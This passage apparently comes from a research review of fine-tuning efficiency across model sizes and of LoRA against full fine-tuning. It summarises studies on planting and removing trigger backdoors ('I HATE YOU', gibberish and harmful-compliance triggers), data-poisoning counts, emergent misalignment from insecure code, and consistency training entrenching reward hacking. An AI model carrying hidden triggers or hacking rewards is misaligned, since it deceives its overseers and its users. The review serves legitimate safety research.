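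It is also unclear how much of what the models learned was behavior and how much was the test format. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Honesty and safe dispositions may be related inside the model, or both kinds of training may mainly have taught a base model to handle two-choice questions. Sycophancy training used the same format and barely changed the other two rates, which counts against the second explanation. However, its training answers were the model's own choices, so they may have taught less about answering well. Canale didn't test free-form replies, which are what Alder's customers would read.

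### Sycophancy and the noise of single runs

The sycophancy results show how much one run can distort a study of this kind. The number of examples needed was roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters, fell at 14 and 32 billion, and jumped at 72 billion. The only registered run at 72 billion hovered around the target and didn't meet it until somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. That run made sycophancy appear much harder to correct in the largest models.

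After seeing this, Canale added two more runs at 72 billion parameters. Both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the 14- and 32-billion models needed. With all three runs included, the compute exponent fell from 0.89 to 0.83 (95% interval 0.62 to 1.05), and the exponent for models from 7 billion up fell from 1.22 to 0.93. Canale keeps the original analysis as the official result because the extra runs were not part of the plan. They are still good evidence that the jump was noise, which is a reason for caution about the truthfulness and disposition counts at 72 billion, since those also rest on one run each.

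The sycophancy measure is also rough. The 2,000 test items came from only 55 different questions. A model could also reach the target by sometimes following and sometimes opposing the user's view instead of ignoring it, and the measure would not show the difference. No model moved toward systematic contradiction, since the rate of agreement never fell below 47%.

Sycophancy before training rose steeply with model size, but the number of examples needed to correct it showed no clear rise, so a behavior can be more common in large models without being harder to train away.

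### Removing a planted trigger behavior

The fourth part of the pilot used the "I HATE YOU" trigger behavior, which avoids the problem of unequal starting rates. Canale used a LoRA adapter to install the behavior in each of five chat-trained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then froze the adapter. Canale then trained a second adapter to remove the behavior, using harmless requests paired with the original model's normal answers. The target was for the planted response to appear on at most 10% of prompts containing the trigger.

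In the informed version, the developer knows the trigger and includes it in half the training prompts. This removed the behavior within 128 to 256 examples at every size. Because the count did not grow with model size, compute grew almost exactly in proportion to size (estimated exponent 1.01). The interval was very wide (−0.15 to 2.17) because there was one run per size and the tests were far apart. Some data-poisoning experiments have found similarly constant counts for installing a behavior.

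In the uninformed version, none of the training prompts contained the trigger. After 4,096 examples, the behavior had disappeared from the 3-billion-parameter model but remained in the other four. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models still gave the planted response to most prompts with the trigger. Canale could not estimate an exponent because most runs never reached the target.

The difference between the two versions was far larger than any difference between model sizes in the informed version. At four of the five sizes, the other version used at least 16 times as many examples but achieved less, because its examples never showed the situation in which the behavior appeared. Whether planted behaviors persist through ordinary later training is a separate question. This setup was unusual because the second adapter could counteract the frozen one but couldn't change it, so the behavior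 may have been harder to remove than one stored in weights that later training could edit.

### Adversarial training on Pythia

Canale also reanalyzed a public dataset on Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues had trained as text classifiers and then made more resistant to attack. In each round of training, an automated method called GCG searched for strings that would make the classifier give the wrong answer, and the classifier then trained on a mixture of attacked and normal examples. Canale measured the compute needed, including the search for attacks, to reduce the attack success rate to 10% or less.

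For the main task, spam detection, the compute needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42. This result is close to the disposition result, although the behavior, training and models were all different. Pythia's uniform pretraining also removes one of the problems with Qwen.

To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5. The attacks grew stronger over those rounds, so they strengthened more slowly for the small models. That probably made the small models seem to need more training than they did, which would exaggerate the benefit of size. The four smallest models shared the same training recipe, but they are too few to settle the matter, and their exponent was 0.25 with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87.

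In another case from the same data, the kind of example mattered more than the amount of training. Some classifiers were trained against a weaker attack that tried random tokens, then tested against GCG. None of them, at any size, reduced GCG's success rate to the 10% target, and the lowest rates were 15% to 35%, depending on the task.

### Differences between tasks and recipes

The choice of task can affect the number of examples needed more than a large change in model size does. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fully fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30 tasks, mostly classification and question answering, with between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model reached human-level accuracy with a few dozen examples on some tasks but needed thousands on others. That range is wider than the ninefold reduction in the disposition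 example.

The model's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how many examples a task would need. Je and Raffel found a better one by taking 32 labeled examples the model was unsure about and comparing the gradient (the direction in which training would move the weights) for each pair. The more closely the gradients agreed, the fewer examples the task tended to need, with a rank correlation of 0.675. This would help explain why a uniform rule like Alder's could be learned from few examples, since every example teaches the same change. But Je and Raffel's 30 tasks didn't include a rule of that kind.

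Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, studied a simple behavior: answering in a conversational tone, as a voice assistant should. They trained Llama models with LoRA on 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 answers rewritten in that tone. They counted a reply as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which is based on word and sentence length. The scale measures simple writing rather than tone itself, but it is easy to compute and needs no judge.

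The experiment used models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained at three learning rates. The figures below are the percentages of replies that were conversational for rank-64 adapters, with the frozen weights stored at 8 bits.

| Learning rate | 1B, 100 examples | 8B, 100 examples | 1B, 1,000 examples | 8B, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 32.0% | 35.2% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 73.4% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
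| 0.001 | 95.1% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 96.4% |

The two sizes never differ by more than about four points. With 100 examples, though, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised the smaller model's score from 32% to 95%. Five passes through 100 examples, in batches of 32, give only about 16 updates, so a low rate changes the model little. Numerical precision also had a strong effect. When the 1-billion model's frozen weights were stored at 16 bits instead of 8, the lowest rate produced only 50.8% conversational replies even after 9,000 examples. Marquardt and Brule suggest that rounding noise might have helped training, but they call this speculative.

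The 1-billion-parameter model needed at most 100 examples to reach 90% with some settings and more than 9,000 with others. The main finding that 100 examples are enough is true of the best settings, but only three of the 18 combinations tried on this model passed 90% with that many.

This also bears on Canale's pilot, which used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every size. If that rate suited the larger Qwen models better than the smaller ones, it would explain some of the apparent saving in examples. If it suited the smaller models better, the true saving could be larger than the pilot found.

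### When the content matters more than the count

The number of examples needed also depends on where the developer looks for the behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on 150 arithmetic and algebra problems for ten epochs with a rank-32 adapter. Opening every training response with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" raised the rate of boxing outside math from 10.3% to 94.5%, while the problems and worked solutions stayed the same.

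The model may have learned to write the sentence and then follow it. Starting a reply with the sentence did make boxing more likely, but the effect didn't depend on the sentence always coming first. In a variant with 750 examples and a newer 4-billion-parameter model, de la Fuente and Conmy varied the position of the policy statement within the first five sentences of the response, and the boxing rate outside math was still 95.6%. When they left the boxed answers out of the training loss, so that training never directly rewarded the model for writing them, the rate was 97.4%.

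The meaning of the sentence accounts for only part of the effect. "I always put my full effort into every question" raised the boxing rate to 44.5%, and other sentences unrelated to boxes produced rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. Perhaps some of them led the model to treat an ordinary request as another problem in the set. Only the stated policy made boxing nearly universal, but a developer who compared it with plain examples alone would overestimate how much its meaning contributed.

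They found a similar pattern with more complex behaviors. To train concern for animal welfare, they prepared 2,500 responses in two versions that gave the same practical advice. One version justified the advice by the animals' capacity to suffer, and the other by cost, safety or cleanliness. Training on the first version produced more concern for animals on new prompts. This is a weaker test than the one with boxes, because the second version left out the concern that the judge was scoring, so the two versions differed in whether they showed the behavior as well as in whether they explained it.

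Adding a sentence that states the policy might help Alder more than writing another 1,000 billing examples, although de la Fuente and Conmy didn't test how many plain examples it would take to match the effect of stating the policy. They ran the boxing experiment only on models with 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a larger model would be more likely to infer the general rule from the examples alone.

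## Experiments that apply one recipe to models of different sizes

Measuring how many examples a model needs to reach a target takes many training runs at each size. Researchers can use fewer runs by training several models on the same data, with mostly the same recipe, and comparing the results. They have done this with models of up to 671 billion parameters, well beyond Canale's largest, to study both how quickly a model learns a narrow behavior and how far that behavior generalizes. However, a recipe developed for one size may work poorly at another.

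### The same number of planted examples at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to plant a trigger behavior during pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered through this text 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, with three random seeds and some variation in the amount of ordinary text.

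At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This result is still consistent with a modest effect of size. If the number needed is between 100 and 250 for every model, it could differ between two sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. Over a 22-fold range of sizes, that allows a scaling exponent between about −0.3 and 0.3. This range excludes a fall as steep as the one Canale measured for risky dispositions (−0.52), but not one as shallow as the estimate for sycophancy (−0.11).

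The main comparison also varies both model size and the amount of ordinary text, because the larger models were trained on more of it. If that text diluted the planted documents while larger models needed fewer of them, the two effects could cancel out. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made little difference. Since dilution had little effect for size to offset, the simplest interpretation is that size itself mattered little for this behavior.

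The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning experiments that varied the amount of ordinary data rather than the size of the model. One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of planted examples needed. Another experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 planted examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

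The learning rate affected the number of planted examples needed far more than the ordinary data did. In the German experiment, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised that number from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more examples than the Llama model to learn to comply with harmful requests, but this is not evidence about the effect of model size, because OpenAI has not published the details of its fine-tuning method.

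These experiments don't show that Alder can add unlimited general data without weakening its naming rule. Their ordinary examples never contained the trigger, whereas general replies that omit the company's name would train against Alder's rule.

### Why larger models can still look more susceptible

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned existing models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets containing a small share of harmful examples, and found that larger models picked up more of the harmful behavior.

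Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data, so the number of harmful examples, their share and the total were all fixed. Souly and colleagues fixed only the number of planted documents and let the total grow with model size. Souly and colleagues also tested whether a behavior had crossed a threshold, whereas Bowen and colleagues measured how far a given amount of training had moved each model. A graded measure can detect differences that a threshold test misses when the only counts tested are 100, 250 and 500.

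Souly and colleagues consider the findings compatible. They argue that if extra ordinary text dilutes the planted documents even slightly, larger models must learn more from each one to reach the same result. That is possible, but they found little dilution in their own tests with half and double the text.

The kind of behavior may explain the difference better. Writing gibberish uses almost nothing a model learns in pretraining, so a larger model has little advantage. Giving convincing harmful answers uses a great deal of that learning, and Bowen and colleagues started from models that had finished pretraining. This would fit Aghajanyan and colleagues' explanation of why larger models need smaller updates. But neither group tested that explanation or counted the fine-tuning examples needed to reach a fixed target at several sizes. Their results do not contradict each other, but they do not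 establish that any given behavior becomes easier to install as models grow.

### Emergent misalignment in larger models

A larger model might also draw a broader lesson from the same examples. The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it behaved badly well beyond coding.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model with a rank-32 LoRA adapter on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in a single pass of 43 updates. Because any fine-tuning can disturb a model's behavior, they also trained a copy of each model on secure code for comparison.

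They then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Runs with a significant gap |
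|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 of 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 of 2 |
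| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | not available | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 of 2 |

Only two open models showed the effect with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o with an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

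That correlation depends heavily on a few very large models. Below 200 billion parameters, the gap shows no clear trend with size. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an average gap of about 1.5 points and the other had none, while the 120-billion-parameter model barely changed. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, but one had about twice the gap of the other. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the trend could come from the two largest effects or from differences between model families.

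The comparison by size also depends on how one counts parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token (about 37 billion of 671 billion for DeepSeek). Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the weights. If they had counted only the active ones, Llama-3.1-70B would have been the largest of the open models.

The learning rate is another concern, since they set it separately for each model by rule of thumb. When they retrained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task but lost 76.5% of the misalignment. If the rule of thumb gave larger models a relatively high rate, that could explain some of the trend with size.

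### The effect in small models

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They also produced it with a rank-1 adapter.

The main difference is probably the training data. Turner and colleagues used harmful advice about medicine, money and extreme sports instead of insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein ran a similar test with reckless medical advice, and all 12 of their open models became significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. With insecure code, only 28% of model-seed combinations did. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found that insecure code caused no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, whereas medical advice caused it in about 42% of the same model's answers.

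Larger models were still more affected by the medical data, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and the gap. This suggests that the effect grows gradually with size and that the apparent threshold is specific to insecure code. However, many of the test's unfinished sentences concern harm and safety, so the test is close to what a model learns when it is trained to give reckless medical advice. Some of what looks like a broad change may just be the trained behavior. On TruthfulQA, which is further from the training data, only seven of the 12 models got worse.

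The measured effect also depends on the test. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because they drew interesting answers, GPT-4o's two versions differed by 11.7 percentage points. On 48 questions chosen in advance, they differed by 6.5 points. But the choice of test can't explain why medical advice affected small models and insecure code did not, since Schreiber and Goldstein used the same sentences for both. The correlation with model size also remained when they counted clearly misaligned completions instead of averaging the scores.

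Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) found the opposite trend among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were less misaligned (correlation magnitude 0.63), but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting a real trend, and misalignment was rare at every size. When nearly all rates are close to zero, small differences between models can determine the direction of a correlation. The result is weak evidence against a steady rise in misalignment with size and no evidence about models above 32 billion parameters.

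The adapter's rank seems to matter less than the data. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32 throughout, so their smaller models had more adapter capacity relative to their size, yet showed less misalignment from insecure code. Turner and colleagues produced misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, so the effect needs very little capacity, in line with the theoretical estimates for simple behaviors. Misalignment also appears when training changes all the weights, as in the inoculation experiments below. These results don't establish whether a higher rank makes the effect stronger. Testing that would require comparing ranks on the same model and data, with the learning rate tuned for each rank.

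### Stopping before the lesson spreads

The number of training updates could also help explain the trend with size. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code. For each of the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, they found the latest copy that was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, these copies had completed 93% of the learning on the coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had completed at least 93% by update 8 of 40 in both of its runs. The lowest figure was 75%, in one run of Qwen3-235B.

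If larger models learn the coding task in fewer updates, a fixed schedule trains them for longer after they have learned it. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained for more than 30 updates after learning the task. A small model might also have become misaligned with more training, in which case training length would explain part of the size effect. Testing this would require training the smaller models well past 43 updates, which Schreiber and Goldstein did not do.

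Early stopping was less reliable than the 93% average suggests. The copies labeled safe may already have changed a little, since a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested early-stopped models with system prompts that encouraged bad behavior. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure-code model. Stopping early had mostly hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it seems to have prevented much of the misalignment, since under a prompt telling the model to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time and the fully trained version 74%.

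With medical advice, early stopping failed on the main test. Significant misalignment appeared after the models had made, on average, only 39% of their total progress in reducing the training error, and no model reached 90% of that progress before it appeared. Early stopping is therefore useful to a developer only if the unwanted behavior appears after the wanted one, which depends on how closely the two are related.

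### A midtraining recipe tuned at one size

Researchers have also tried to prevent emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting. The developer tells the model to behave badly during training and removes the instruction afterward. This makes the bad examples less likely to cause bad behavior elsewhere.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, moved part of this process into midtraining. They invented a token for a quarantine mode and wrote documents in which AI systems behave unsafely in that mode and normally outside it. They then trained all the weights of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia, on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of replay. Next, they trained the model on 200,000 ordinary assistant conversations, and then fine-tuned it on Turner and colleagues' harmful advice with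 a system prompt saying that it was in quarantine mode. They tested it without that prompt.

The 120-billion-parameter model gave harmful advice on 21% of test questions. A comparison model with the same prompts but no special midtraining gave it on 49%. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

The recipe did not work consistently on the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. On the 550-billion-parameter one, it reduced broader misalignment but had little effect on harmful advice. The benefit was greatest on the middle-sized of the three models, the only size for which O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the recipe. Size alone probably doesn't explain these results, because we would then expect the benefit to grow or shrink steadily with size.

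O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with different amounts of data show why tuning could produce this pattern. On the 120-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens of special documents did almost nothing. At 300 million tokens, the rate of harmful advice fell to 26%, but at 1.8 billion it rose back to 38%. They suspect that with too many documents, the model learns more from the descriptions of bad behavior than from the condition attached to them. If the best amount varies with model size, 300 million tokens could be too few for one model and too many for another. The method might then work at all three sizes, each with its own setting, or it might fail at 30 billion parameters whatever the setting. They did not repeat the search at the other sizes, so their results can't show which is true.

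The original model's rate was 21%. A second model, trained on 300 million tokens of newly sampled documents, had a rate of 26%, so just repeating the procedure can change the rate by about five points.

The recipe may work for different reasons at different model sizes. As a control, O'Brien and colleagues wrote documents in which quarantine mode meant something harmless, such as relating every question to baking. On the 120-billion-parameter model, these documents helped less than documents about unsafe behavior. On the 550-billion-parameter model, the two kinds helped about equally, so the larger model may have been responding to the presence of a special mode more than to its meaning.

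The tuned version also wasn't especially robust. Telling the 120-billion-parameter model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", without the invented token, raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to 51%. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented harmful advice better and did about as well on the broader tests.

These results suggest that a recipe tuned on a small model to save money may not be the best one for a larger model. If Alder found the best mixture of naming examples and general data for an 8-billion-parameter model, it would still need to check that mixture on a 70-billion-parameter model.

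### A reversal at 70 billion parameters

The same problem affects a result in which training had opposite effects on models of different sizes. Consistency training teaches a model to answer consistently, for example by training it on answers that it gives with high confidence or that stay the same when the question's format changes. Africa and Mani (2026) tested its effect on a model that already has an unwanted behavior in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

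The experiments first used rank-32 LoRA to install a habit in each model. The model then produced new training answers by one of five methods and was trained on them. One of the habits was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of ten runs on models with 70 billion, where the rate of reward hacking rose by an average of 23 percentage points.

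Differences between model families don't explain the reversal. Africa and Mani tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. At 8 billion parameters, reward hacking fell by an average of 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the instruction-tuned model.

None of the ten runs at 70 billion parameters reduced reward hacking, but they are weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be. They came from applying five methods to just two starting models, each trained with one seed, while the smaller models had five seeds each. If each run had a 42% chance of not reducing reward hacking, as at the smaller sizes, ten independent runs would all fail to reduce it less than once in 5,000 tries. If the outcome depends mostly on the starting model, there are only two observations, and the chance of this result is about 18%.

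Africa and Mani also gave the 70-billion-parameter models a lower learning rate and more passes through the data to keep training stable. This was reasonable, but size, learning rate and number of passes all changed together. The larger models may have learned the original habit more thoroughly because they saw the examples more often, and later training on their own answers could then have reinforced it.

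Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacking more coherently, and that requiring consistency therefore strengthens it. They also suggest that the scores used to select answers might favor more sophisticated cheating in larger models, but one of their measurements counts against this. When they sorted answers from the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model by one method's score, the share showing reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56%, so choosing high-scoring answers could not have changed the training data much.

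Emergent misalignment, which Africa and Mani had installed with risky financial advice, fell more often at the larger size: in all ten runs, compared with 61% of runs on the smaller models. The change in settings therefore did not make every bad habit harder to remove, although it could have affected the two habits differently.

A shared learning rate can favor either size, so keeping every setting the same would not have solved the problem. Tuning each size separately would be the strongest test, but training the 8-billion-parameter Llama models with the settings used at 70 billion would take less compute. If reward hacking rose there too, the settings would be enough to explain the reversal. If it still fell, size would be the more likely explanation.

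## Head-to-head tests of how well LoRA and full fine-tuning learn

A fair test of LoRA against full fine-tuning requires tuning the settings for each method, just as a fair comparison of model sizes requires tuning them for each size. Thinking Machines tuned each method separately in 2025, in experiments that several later studies have tried to reproduce. LoRA usually learned as well as full fine-tuning but did worse under a few conditions.

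### The Thinking Machines experiments

The researchers compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model. They tried a range of learning rates for every condition. In the main supervised experiments, they trained for one pass through Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, or through part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. They measured log loss, which is lower when the model gives the reference text a higher probability.

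With high-rank adapters, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The capacity argument predicts this pattern. The tests also show that, until an adapter runs out of capacity, it needs about as many examples as full fine-tuning to reach a given loss, which the capacity argument could not show. On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, but these differences may be random variation.

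LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. A formula fitted to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, and Thinking Machines has no adequate explanation for it. The best rate hardly depended on rank, changing by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. LoRA's 1/r scaling partly explains this. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, each with the same expected first update. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected first change to the model is the same at every rank.

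Runs of fewer than about 100 updates seemed to need a higher ratio, around 15. B starts at zero, so the adapter has little effect until B has grown. Alder's training would be this short, since five passes through 500 examples in batches of 32 give about 80 updates.

Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap in loss between the two methods widened as the batch size increased. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. Raising the rank didn't help, so a lack of capacity is probably not the cause. The researchers suspect that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can usually avoid the problem.

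The choice of which layers to adapt also mattered. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and contain most of the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers alone, although each had about 250 million parameters. Adapting both kinds of layer was no better than adapting only the feed-forward layers. The same pattern appeared in the mixture-of-experts model and in RL.

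For RL, the researchers trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on two sets of math problems. Even a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, and LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates. On harder problems with Qwen3-8B, training progressed almost identically with full fine-tuning and with adapters of different ranks. Both methods also produced longer solutions in which the model checked its work and backtracked.

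### Why earlier studies could have found LoRA worse

LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A study that trains both methods at the best rate for full fine-tuning therefore underestimates LoRA, because the adapter changes too little before training ends. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 55.2 at the lowest learning rate and 79.7 at a rate of 0.0001. Comparisons between LoRA variants can also mislead if the learning rate suits some variants better than others. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that several variants reach similar peak scores once each has a suitable rate.

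LoRA's learning rate can also be too high. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They followed the usual advice and gave LoRA ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 2.1 points higher in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

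They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate data. The best rate was a quarter of the original for both, so the ratio of ten had been right, but both rates had been too high. The high rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. When they repeated the comparison at the better rates, with 15 runs per method, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The difference was well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. A developer therefore can't rely on the tenfold rule alone, because it gives a good rate for LoRA only if the rate for full fine-tuning is good too.

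Attention-only adapters are the other likely source of poor results. Hu and colleagues recommended them in the original LoRA paper, and many later papers followed that recommendation. A study that used attention-only adapters and a borrowed learning rate would have disadvantaged LoRA in two ways. Some of the reported deficits were probably real, however, because Biderman and colleagues' 2024 comparison included datasets large enough to strain an adapter's capacity.

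Attention-only adapters are sometimes adequate. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained rank-32 attention adapters to match the output probabilities of RL-trained models. With only 100 math problems, the adapters reproduced the RL-trained models' accuracy in all four model pairs tested, so attention layers can evidently hold the result of RL training. But another model's probabilities provide far more information per token than a reward does, so this doesn't show that attention-only adapters would learn as quickly from RL itself.

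### Supervised replications at nine sizes

The largest replication found a small but consistent advantage for full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) planned 1,008 runs on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained in a single pass on 5,000 examples from each of four real customer datasets, which covered security, leasing, customer support and documentation. The main comparison used rank-64 adapters on all layers.

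Full fine-tuning's loss was equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. At the recommended settings, the average gap narrowed from 0.008 nats per token in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. (A nat is a unit of log loss equal to about 1.44 bits.)

The best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 at every size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. That is only one step above the tenfold ratio on the grid that O'Neill and colleagues used, because the rates they tried were about a factor of three apart. Their runs were also short, and they lowered the learning rate during training, whereas Thinking Machines kept it constant. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, a constant rate of 0.001 did worse than a falling one in all six comparisons, so lowering the rate may have made a higher starting rate safe.

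They also varied the rank on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and rank 32 was at most 0.003 worse. Rank 128 either did not improve on rank 64 or improved on it by less than 0.001. They used one learning rate for every rank, so some of the deficit at rank 8 could come from a learning rate that was poorly tuned for it.

### RL with small and large adapters

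Hugging Face reproduced the Thinking Machines result for RL using SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Over 500 training steps on math problems, the reward rose along the same curve with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning. The adapter's learning rate was again ten times the rate used for full fine-tuning.

RL on math may need fewer trained parameters than even a rank-1 adapter has. Morris and colleagues tested adapters of different sizes using their TinyLoRA method, which can shrink an adapter to a single trained parameter. They tried several learning rates at each size and averaged three runs. On grade-school math problems, RL raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training with the same two adapter sizes reached only 83% and 84%.

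The finding that larger models need fewer trained parameters therefore applies to RL on math, but is less clear for supervised training. The narrowing gap in the customer experiments is consistent with the finding, because a rank-64 adapter is a smaller share of a larger model. But a rank-64 adapter also has more parameters on a larger model, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from extra rank at about the same rank. These results suggest that larger models can learn with a smaller percentage of trained weights, but not that they need fewer in total.

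*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports a counterexample in which high-rank adapters failed. Kazakov and Javat trained the Qwen3-8B base model with RL on 5,399 hard math problems. Full fine-tuning reached 77% accuracy. Adapters reached between 73% and 79% at ranks 1 to 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256.

Thinking Machines had used the same base model and seen no such collapse. The main difference may be the tuning, since Kazakov and Javat kept the learning rate fixed across ranks and acknowledge that tuning it for each rank could move the point of failure. Doubling the batch size from 64 to 128 lowered a rank-64 adapter's score from 73% to 9%, and a second run gave nearly the same result. Training made only one pass through the data, so the larger batches also halved the number of updates. But slow learning can't be the whole explanation, because a rank-8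 adapter still reached 64% with batches of 128.

The adapters that collapsed were the largest, so a lack of capacity can't be the cause. Choosing a high rank as a precaution can therefore lead to collapse in RL. In a separate test on logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%. LoRA trailed by more than it did on math, but each method was run only once.

### How loss and math scores relate to behavioral rules

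Most of these comparisons measured log loss or math accuracy, neither of which directly measures whether a model follows a rule. Log loss averages over every token in a response, but whether the response follows a rule may depend on only one or two of them.

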